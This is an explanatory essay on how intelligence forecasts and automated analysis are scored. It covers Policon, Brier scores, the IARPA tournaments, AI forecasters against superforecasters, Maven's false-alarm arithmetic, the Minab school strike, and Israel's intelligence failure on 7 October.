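Feder published an evaluation of Policon in 1995. He described the test more informally in a 2007 magazine profile of Bueno de Mesquita, which the Hoover Institution republished. He said that the CIA had run the model on "scores of issues", always before the events took place, and that it was accurate 90% of the time.

According to Bueno de Mesquita's account of the 1995 evaluation, the analysts also pointed in the right direction about 90% of the time, but their forecasts were less precise than the model's. Feder distinguished between forecasts that hit the target and those that hit the bull's eye. The model hit the bull's eye about 60% of the time, twice as often as the analysts who had supplied its data. In the cases Feder examined where the model and the analysts disagreed, the model was right.

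This is an impressive result if it holds up, but both sources had a stake in it. Feder used the model, and Bueno de Mesquita ran a company that sold forecasts made with it for at least $50,000 a project. Someone also had to decide afterwards whether each forecast had hit the target, and vague forecasts are easier to count as hits. Feder complained that the analysts' reports were vague even when they were right, so their 90% may overstate their accuracy.

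The significance of the accuracy rate also depends on how hard the issues were. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had spent years testing political experts, objected that 90% is no achievement for someone predicting that it will not rain in Phoenix. Bueno de Mesquita replied with a list of the issues, including who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, whether a dispute over wage indexing would bring down the Italian government, and whether a coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. The CIA has declassified these questions but not the dates when it asked them, so it is difficult to judge how obvious the answers were. A later forecast for the Pentagon looks easy. In 2004 Bueno de Mesquita predicted that al-Qaeda would not attack the United States before the presidential election. He was right, but most months pass without such an attack.

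Tetlock also argued that individual experts are easy to beat, because a plain average of several experts' forecasts usually beats them too. Bueno de Mesquita answered with a test against a different simple rule, which assumed that nothing would change. He fed a newer version of his model 1980 data on about 100 countries and had it predict how democratic each would be in every year to 2008. The model did worse than the no-change rule in the 1980s but better on almost every measure after 1990. However, he ran the test after the fact, using a theory that he and his colleagues had developed when they already knew how the Cold War had ended. The test also doesn't settle Tetlock's point about averaging, which would require comparing Policon with a simple weighted average of the numbers the CIA's analysts had typed in.

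The CIA used the models on many issues, but they never became the usual method of political analysis. Feder blamed the agency's culture, in which an analyst was "someone who writes reports" and people who used models were "methodologists". The 2007 profile still described winning over policymakers as slow and difficult. Bueno de Mesquita was still making the case for such models to the agencies in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* (2011), where he presented them as a complement to expert knowledge.

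### The Brier score

Forecasters can avoid arguments about what counts as a bull's eye by giving probabilities for events that either happen or do not. The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome across all questions. Each forecast is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

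Suppose seven of ten events occur. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.5² = 0.25. One who says 70% every time scores (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. A third says 90% for the seven events that occur and 30% for the other three, and scores (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.034.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that the Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, under which forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. Squaring the errors gives the score this property. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if they say so. If they exaggerate to 90%, their expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

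The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to tell the cases that will happen from those that won't. The two can be measured separately by grouping forecasts with the same probability. The calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that occurred, averaged over all the forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, here 70%, averaged in the same way. The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus discrimination, plus a term for the uncertainty in the set of questions, which here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

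| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for the seven, 30% for the three | 0.034 | 0.21 | 0.034 |

The forecaster who always says 70% is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which of the ten events to prepare for. The best of the three forecasters is a little too cautious, since every event rated at 90% happened and none of those rated at 30% did.

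A low score can also mean that the questions were easy, as in Tetlock's Phoenix example. If one country in a hundred has a coup this year, a program that gives every country a 1% chance scores about 0.01 but gives no useful warning. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of language models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, therefore compares their scores with the base rate, or how often such events happen.

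Forecasts lose some accuracy when analysts express probabilities in words instead of numbers. *Value of Precision* (2017) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal expressions of probability, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, such as the seven bands of ICD 203. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, and extreme probabilities or short deadlines did not fully explain the loss.

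### IARPA's forecasting tournaments

Agencies also have a political reason to score their forecasts. Critics blame them for missing an attack and then for raising a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers (*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, 2011) argued that only accuracy measures agreed by both parties could end this "accountability ping-pong", and that the measures had to be transparent enough to show that nobody had politicised the estimates.

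The two psychologists soon had a chance to test such measures in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, under its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. Research teams recruited volunteers and looked for the best way to combine their forecasts. A typical question was whether a certain president would leave office before a certain date, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*. Volunteers answered with probabilities and could revise them until the question closed.

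The University of Pennsylvania group led by Tetlock and Mellers won the tournament. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a paper on what made the group's forecasters accurate, starts from earlier psychological research that found people's intuitive predictions mostly poor. The tournament gave some reason to think people can improve. The group's volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions, as Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds* reported. Volunteers in teams did about 10% better than those working alone, and training in probability also helped. The group called its most accurate volunteers superforecasters.

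In a prediction market inside the intelligence community, officers with access to secret information bet on the same questions that volunteers were forecasting. Oliver, who checked the data for a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the forecasts that did roughly 30% better than this market combined those of thousands of ordinary volunteers with those of several dozen superforecasters. People often describe this result, not quite accurately, as superforecasters beating professional intelligence analysts by 30%. The reason for the gap is still unclear, but suggestions in that discussion include the formula for combining forecasts, the gift cards that the volunteers received, and a tendency to overvalue information because it is secret.

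Agencies also don't normally report to policymakers through a prediction market. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the intelligence community's market with its written reports. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and posted the same questions on the market. Because the reports expressed their forecasts in words, the researchers asked experienced analysts who had not taken part in the market to turn each one into a probability. The market was more accurate. But the reports' scores depended on how other people read them, so a report could score worse because of an ambiguous phrase even if its author had a sound estimate in mind. A published reply reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*.

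IARPA's next contest, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, began in 2017 and asked research teams to combine people with machines. One team, led from the University of Southern California, built SAGE, which showed volunteers statistical forecasts next to the questions and then merged human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters who had done well. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2023), by Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, reports that 1,085 people worked on 398 questions over eight months, and that the hybrid system was more accurate than a human-only baseline. Skilled forecasters who saw the machine's forecasts also did better than those who saw only historical data.

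A machine can improve a combined forecast without being better than people, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose a crowd gave two events probabilities of 60% and 90%, a program gave them 90% and 60%, and both events happened. The crowd and the program each score 0.085, but their average, 75% for both events, scores better, at 0.0625. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) applies this idea to language models. It defines a model's "relative competence" as the predictive value it adds to an existing forecast, such as one from a crowd or a market. This is probably the more useful measure for an agency that already employs analysts.

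American agencies have been slow to build on the tournaments. Perry World House's *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022) blamed bureaucratic obstacles for the failure of earlier attempts, and pointed to Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's forecasting platform, as evidence that such an attempt can succeed. It also warned that a platform needs people to choose the questions and get the forecasts to policymakers.

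### Language models against skilled forecasters in late 2026

Until recently, skilled human forecasters were clearly ahead of language models. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still beat every leading language model by a modest margin on ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasts about real events. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101.

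By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had closed or nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast. ForecastBench generates some questions automatically from data such as share prices and conflict records, and these suit a machine that can look up many figures. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which more often concern one-off events.

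Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputed the claim. Its *Not So Fast* objected that the institute compares the newest AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024. The company has an obvious interest, but the institute had itself listed the comparison as a weakness. The institute relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

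For questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so a program can do well by staying close to that price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. An analyst working on a secret weapons programme usually has no market price to start from, so these scores may overstate how much a program would help that analyst.

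The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professional forecasters and AI programs (bots) answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) published the latest figures on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The scores below are in Metaculus's own points per question. Zero means the best bots, working as a team, did as well as the professionals, and a negative score means they did worse.

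| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap of 0.26 points is small compared with the variation from question to question, and Wilson could not tell whether the professionals were really ahead. The best individual people still did better than the best programs. Professionals took the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Most bots were much weaker than the leaders, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. An agency that bought a forecasting program would therefore have to test that specific program.

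Other observers think machines are level with the best human forecasters or slightly ahead. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. On 20 August, a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest, and bots held five of the top ten places. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems.

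These contests are more convincing than older papers in which language models "forecast" events that had already happened, because the outcome may be in a model's training data or turn up in a search. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of the evidence, does not accept such papers as proof that any bot matches superforecasters. Live contests rule out this leak, but they use public questions, and no published contest has tested language models against analysts working with secret material.

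### Which intelligence judgments can be scored

Forecasts make up a large share of strategic intelligence assessments, and many could be given a Brier score if analysts stated a probability and said in advance what would count as the event happening. "The president will probably leave office by 1 June" is much easier to score than "The president will face growing pressure", because people can disagree afterwards about whether the pressure grew.

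Estimates about the past or present are harder to score. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* cites the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran, whose key judgments covered when Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme, whether it had restarted it, and how much fissile material it had imported. Each of these questions has a true answer, so reviewers could score the estimates if inspectors or defectors later revealed it, as the Iraq Survey Group did for Iraq's weapons. A question that stays unresolved, like the origin of COVID-19, does not count towards a forecaster's score.

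Policymakers often ask conditional questions, such as how Iran would respond to new sanctions. If the sanctions are never imposed, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the tasks that AI systems have not yet been shown to do well. Warnings are also hard to score, because when a government acts on a forecast of an attack and prevents it, the forecast looks like a false alarm.

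Some of an analyst's work is not forecasting. In the essay *The Limits of Prediction*, CIA analyst Bobby W. (2019) borrows a sports comparison from a former head of the agency's analysis, in which analysts are best at writing scouting reports, which describe how each side plays, while policymakers tend to want the final score. A good scouting report can help a policymaker without naming a winner, but it gives no probability to check against the outcome.

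Present intentions, such as Putin's in 2016, are the hardest case, because even a leader's own later account of them might be false. An agency can turn part of a judgment about intentions into dated questions, such as whether Russian state media will attack a particular candidate by a given day. A program with an excellent record on those questions could still be wrong about the intention, because different motives can lead to the same broadcast.

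## Maven: automated detection in satellite and drone imagery

Detecting objects in images should be easier to score than a judgment about Putin's intentions, because anyone with access to the image can check the result. The Pentagon started Maven, the best-known American program for this work, in 2017, when its drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from the Washington policy group SCSP, describes Maven's core function as detecting and labelling objects in images and video.

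The backlog has grown. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At that rate, about 31,000 analysts would have to work every day of the year to review all of Maxar's images.

### From the image to the commander's screen

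The name Maven now covers two products. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and makes maps for the military, runs NGA Maven, a set of computer-vision models trained to recognise objects in pictures. The Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir, displays the models' detections on a map alongside other intelligence.

A detector learns from images in which people have already marked the objects. NGA planned to spend more than $700 million on such labelling, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. A typical detector scores each candidate object in a new image for how closely it resembles, say, a missile launcher. Engineers choose a threshold, and the program flags everything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms.

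The Smart System draws a yellow box around each possible target on the screen, and analysts are supposed to confirm or correct the label. The same map shows radar tracks, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and compares the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Language models, so far Anthropic's Claude, answer questions about documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections (CSIS).

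Responsibility for Maven has moved several times. It began in the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence. In 2022 the Biden administration divided it between NGA and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. NGA took over the imagery work in January 2023, while the digital office paid for the Smart System's licences and managed its text functions. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the digital office to take over all oversight of the Smart System. NGA therefore builds the detector but does not control the system commanders use to act on its output. NGA's own analysts also use the platform, and MeriTalk (2025) reported a $28 million contract to give more of them access.

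Most details of Maven's use in combat are secret, but in February 2024 Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that its algorithms had helped identify the targets of American air strikes. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, calls this the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from the strikes in Iraq. It is not publicly known whether a Maven detection was connected to that casualty.

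### What the public accuracy figures measure

In early tests whose results became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Its training images were weighted towards deserts, and it did worse in other terrain. These figures are out of date because NGA has kept retraining the models. In 2023, for example, DefenseScoop's *NGA working with combatant commands to integrate ‘Maven’ AI capabilities into workflows* reported that the agency was using images of wrecked equipment from Ukraine.

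NGA now says Maven's models have improved "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no percentages. The newer public numbers mostly measure speed or volume. Analysts sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with Maven's help, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using the Smart System matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. An unnamed NGA official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster.

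These numbers don't measure how many of the extra targets were correctly labeled. CSIS writes that the Smart System can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the figures it cites are for output and staffing. The Pentagon's inspector general has evaluated Maven, but the evaluation is classified.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a study by the research organisation RAND for the Pentagon, points out that people and programs can have the same error rate but make errors on different images. People might struggle in poor light, for example, while a program might struggle with crowded scenes. If an enemy moves its launchers mainly at dusk, a commander can learn little from equal overall error rates about how reliably people or the program would spot them.

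### Why most flags can be false alarms

The early figures also lack a false-alarm rate, so nobody can work out how often a flag is right. That share depends heavily on how rare the object is. Suppose an agency cuts a satellite image into 10,000 tiles, 20 of which contain a missile launcher. Its detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the empty tiles.

| | Launcher | No launcher | Total |
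|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 19 | about 200 | about 219 |
| **Not flagged** | 1 | about 9,780 | about 9,781 |
| **Total** | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 19 of the 219 flags are right, or about 9%. Many people would guess 95%, but that is the share of launchers that get a flag, and the analyst needs the share of flags that point to a launcher. Statisticians call the second number precision. If *p* is the share of tiles with a launcher, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

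precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Empty tiles outnumber those with launchers by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate on empty tiles can produce far more false alarms than true detections. Finding every launcher would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would raise it to 49%.

Searching an area with more launchers has much the same effect. If 200 of the 10,000 tiles contained one, the original detector would give 190 true flags and 196 false ones, so about half its flags would be right. An analyst who learned to trust the program on images of a missile base would therefore trust the same program far too much on images of open countryside.

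A second sensor can reduce false alarms. NGA is developing systems that combine ordinary photographs with radar, infrared and text, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Suppose a radar detector with the same error rates checks the 219 flagged tiles, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. It would confirm about 18 of the 19 launchers and only four of the 200 false alarms. This would raise precision to 82% but miss one more launcher. If both detectors mistake tanker lorries for launchers, however, the second will confirm many of the first one's mistakes, and the analyst will be more confident without good reason.

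A detector whose flags are usually wrong can still be very useful. An analyst who opens the 219 flagged tiles finds 19 of the 20 launchers without looking at the other 9,781. Problems arise when someone later in the process treats an unchecked flag as a finding, or when the analyst has dismissed so many false alarms that they look at a real launcher just as briefly.

### Choosing a measure that fits the task

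The detector in this example is 98% accurate, if accuracy means the share of all tiles it labels correctly. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate, since 9,980 tiles are empty. Ish and colleagues make the same point about missile warning. A base is rarely under attack, so most of a warning system's correct results are times when it gives no warning. The system can therefore have a high accuracy score and still perform poorly during the few minutes of an attack.

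They propose starting instead from what the analyst does next. They imagine an analyst who receives 10,000 images a day, ten of them useful, and has time to look at 100. If the analyst picks images at random, they find one useful image every ten days on average. The analyst's agency can buy either of two hypothetical systems.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful images flagged | 62% | 10% |
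| Useless images correctly left unflagged | 98% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 99% |
| Useful images found per day, reviewing 100 | 3 | 1 |
| Images to review per day to match random search | 3.3 | 10 |

System 2 is more accurate, but the analyst finds three times as many useful images with System 1. A buyer who asked only for accuracy would therefore choose the less useful system, and a contract that rewarded accuracy would lead engineers to build it.

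The better choice can also depend on how much time the analyst has. System 1 flags about 206 images a day, of which about six are useful, so an analyst who can open only 100 misses half of the useful ones. A hypothetical stricter version might flag only 13, of which three are useful. An analyst with time for 13 images would find three with the stricter version and usually none with System 1. At 100 images a day the two are about equal, and at 206 System 1 finds twice as many. Ish and colleagues calculate that the best threshold usually makes a system flag about as many items as the analyst can review. An agency that cuts its staff after buying a detector may therefore need to reset the threshold.

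By design, the model sets no dollar value on a missed launcher. An advertiser can weigh a wasted advert against a lost sale because both are measured in dollars, but a disrupted day at an air base and the deaths from a surprise attack have no common unit. The model instead estimates how many useful items an analyst will probably miss for each amount of time spent, and a commander decides whether that number is acceptable. The model is considerably simplified. For example, it assumes that analysts pick at random among the flagged images, when in practice they would probably start with the most suspicious.

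The misses also affect analysts who never use the detector. Suppose only software scans most satellite images, and an analyst finds no image to support an agent's report of a launcher. That absence is decent evidence that the launcher isn't there if the detector misses one launcher in twenty, but weak evidence if it misses four in ten. Analysts working on the Iraq estimate could at least ask a colleague how hard people had looked. An analyst who relies on an automated search needs to know its miss rate for that kind of object and terrain.

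Measuring that rate precisely takes many test images. In an example from Ish and colleagues, a tank detector labels 72 of 100 test images correctly, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 62.5% to 80%. Rare objects are a greater problem because there are fewer images of them to test on. A detector that finds 19 of 20 launchers in a test has a measured detection rate of 95%, but the true rate could be as low as about 75%. The test images must also resemble those the detector will process in use, and an adversary can make them outdated by fielding a new model of tank soon after the test.

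### What accreditation examines

In 2024, NGA began a pilot scheme called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models to accredit imagery models. (GEOINT is geospatial intelligence, which comes from satellite images and other data tied to a location.) Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, explained the purpose in DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). He said that a strike depends on positive identification and that a mistake might require "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation". He hoped the scheme would eventually lead to a common standard across the Defense Department.

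Accreditors evaluate "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures" (NGA, 2024). This could expose a developer who tested a model on the images used to train it, or only on images of deserts. The announcement specifies no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate. Whitworth also described the aim in ethical terms, saying he wanted anyone who used the agency's code to understand that "we're staying principled" (Federal News Network, 2024). Alongside the pilot, NGA started a training course that ends with developers and users signing a pledge to use AI responsibly.

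By May 2026 the agency was inviting companies to submit computer-vision models to a 90-day accreditation process. Accredited models count as vetted for operational use, according to SpaceNews, and their makers may have an advantage in bidding for government contracts. A pass should give a buyer some confidence that the developer tested the model competently. It can't show an analyst whether a particular flag is right, which in the launcher example depended on the terrain as much as on the model. A pass also goes out of date. RAND's researchers recommend regular retesting because the objects change and because people start using a system in ways its buyers did not plan.

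One such change is to let the detector's output go straight to the reader.

### Reports without human hands

In June 2025 Whitworth announced that NGA was circulating intelligence that "no human hands" had helped produce or send, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. Each product has a standard border that reads "machine-generated GEOINT". Whitworth said commanders, the defense secretary and the president needed to know when intelligence was machine-generated so they could judge the risk and ask further questions. He suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 intelligence organisations to label such reports routinely.

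The label includes a matrix showing whether software interpreted the image, sent out the report, or both. This matters because a reader of a report that identifies an aircraft can rely on an analyst's judgment if software only sent the report, but is relying on the detector if software made the identification. Software also fills in the matrix, using information about the product.

NGA would not release the template or the full wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes an error rate. Readers would need one to act sensibly on a report, because the label "machine-generated" is equally accurate whether a detector's flags are right 9% or 99% of the time. Readers could also stop noticing the label after seeing it on many reports.

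RAND's way of measuring a detector depends on an analyst who opens the flagged images and throws out the false alarms, so it doesn't work for software that writes reports automatically. Ish and colleagues suggest holding such software to the standards that agencies already use for human work. Under ICD 203, its reports would describe the quality of the image and the model and state how uncertain the identification is. A detector's score between 0 and 1 is not enough to express that uncertainty unless someone has checked that the scores are well calibrated.

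Whitworth said that for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, a model may need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check". How much the check helps depends on what the person can see and how much time they have.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the southern city of Minab. The strike killed at least 165 civilians, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) put the number of children killed at about 120. In the war's first 24 hours, American forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it.

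Several facts do not depend on unnamed officials. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show a wall between the two by 2016. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the wall to 2015 and found that the school also had its own entrances by early 2016. Air Force Times reported that the school had a website and was active on social media. There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile at the base on the same day, and experts judged fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. According to Just Security, the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks.

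The explanations for the strike come from people who spoke to the press, mostly anonymously. In March a US official told the Post that the cause was probably an intelligence error about the target's location. Other reports described a preliminary military inquiry that attributed the strike to an outdated target entry from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder, summarising the LA Times, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and noted them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Officials reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

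The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it was recent enough to show the wall, and the outdated part would have been the database description, which people continued to accept although the image contradicted it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that specialists can compare old and new satellite images for changes, but military experts did not know whether anyone had requested a comparison. Without one, a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

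Semafor's sources blamed people, but later accounts gave software a larger role. In September the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) relayed a report that listed outdated intelligence and faults in the rapid, AI-assisted targeting system among the causes. Newsweek's account in November, which also drew on press reports citing US officials, mentions ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Critics had already said that the bombing as a whole relied too much on AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web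 (2026).

These accounts can be reconciled. On the reported facts, the mistake came from the database, which already described the school as a naval building, rather than from a false alarm like the one in the launcher example. But a faster system acts on more entries from the same database. If one entry in 200 is badly out of date, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit a wrong one every two days on average, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit five a day. At 1,000 a day, a force strikes a new target every 86 seconds, though planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war, so the pace doesn't show how long anyone spent checking the school.

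A published inquiry could settle much of this by showing which program put the school on the list, what the screen displayed and who approved it. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether it had used AI, including the Maven Smart System, to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon had opened a formal investigation that month. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), republished by Egypt Independent, reported that the findings had sat with a military command for months. It also reported that, as of early July, leaders had not ordered a review of all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency typically does such reviews, which CNN's sources said almost always follow soon after a noteworthy strike.

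Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article on the partisan site Crust News, relayed a Bloomberg report that the investigation was nearly finished. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reportedly told staff that the findings would not be published until at least 3 November, the day of the midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

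## Israeli military intelligence before and after 7 October 2023

At 6:29 a.m. on 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked Israel from the Gaza Strip. About 5,500 attackers crossed through 114 breaches in the border fence, under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones, according to Israeli army figures that JNS published. They killed about 1,200 people. The army's Military Intelligence Directorate, whose Unit 8200 intercepts communications, had issued no warning of an invasion.

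Many Israelis believed the army missed warnings of the 7 October attack partly because it had too much faith in technology. In April 2024 journalists made a similar accusation about the war that followed. They reported that officers did almost no checking before approving air strikes on people a program had picked out, in which case the army may have accepted wrong answers.

### The plan and the people who took it seriously

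Israeli intelligence obtained an outline of Hamas's attack plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", in 2018 and a much more detailed version in May 2022. Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described forces that Hamas hoped to build, not an attack it was about to carry out, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*.

In July 2022 the head of the Operations Division of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) ordered preparations based on Hamas's attack plan, but nobody carried them out, Ynet reported. His successor was never briefed on the plan, according to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*. The chief of staff learned of it only after the attack. The most extreme scenario Southern Command had prepared for was several dozen attackers at six to eight points, but Hamas breached the fence in at least 14 times as many places.

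Only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them, a sergeant in Unit 8200 known as "V.", had noticed that Hamas was rehearsing it. In an email quoted by the American research organisation IDA, V. warned shortly before the attack that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". The recipients included the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, the force guarding the border. He had firmly rejected the scenario, according to Arutz Sheva's *בג"ץ התיר לפרסם* (2026), which named him that October after Israel's High Court allowed it.

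In the weeks before the attack, the army set up "red teams" to challenge its view that Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement. The teams reported at the end of September and largely agreed with that view.

Interception also worked on the night before the attack. Brigadier General Yossi Sariel, then Unit 8200's commander, said afterwards that "we saw Hamas activating SIM cards and mobilizing emergency assets". Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reported that the army's inquiry counted five warning signs that night, but that officers also saw reassuring signs and found harmless explanations for the rest. Many senior officers received only part of the information. Yehoshua reported in *October 7 was not an accident* that Sariel argued Hamas would have called off almost the whole attack if the army had moved tanks to the border and launched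 drones. Sariel had resigned over the failure and was complaining that lower ranks were taking the blame, so he had a motive to emphasise other commanders' decisions.

### What the inquiries found about technology

The army released its main inquiries in February 2025. The one on military intelligence mostly describes a mistaken belief that Hamas was a pragmatic movement. Officers concentrated on its rockets and looked for explanations that fitted the prevailing view. "An illusion of certainty was created," the investigators wrote (quoted in Zitun, *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*). They compared the failure to Pearl Harbor and to the surprise attack on Israel in 1973, neither of which involved automated analysis.

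A panel of former officers led by the retired general Sami Turgeman then reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. In its November 2025 summary, quoted by JNS, the panel said that the attack did not come from "a lack of information" and that direct intelligence should have led to an alert. The panel also criticised the handling of Jericho Wall and a culture that tolerated poor norms, according to i24NEWS. Its recommendations included making early warning a top priority of the Intelligence Directorate, Israel National News reported.

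Fewer of the findings are about technology, and most of those concern the border. The army had invested heavily in a barrier with remote observation systems. According to the February inquiries, this gave the army a false sense of security and led it to station fewer troops there. A summary by the Center for Israel Education lists "overreliance on technological surveillance" among the findings. With fewer troops at the border, the defence depended more on the observation systems, and in the year before the war Hamas had improved its ability to hit them with rockets and explosive drones.

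Roni Numa, the retired general who leads a separate inquiry into how the army handled Jericho Wall, made a more specific criticism in July 2026. He said that serious people in the units had believed a speech-to-text program could replace Arabic-speaking listeners, Israel National News reported. Even a complete transcript can lose things that a listener who knows the culture would notice, such as an unusual tone or an expression that means something different in Gaza. But in his public remarks, Numa did not identify a conversation that the program got wrong, or one that a listener would have understood in time.

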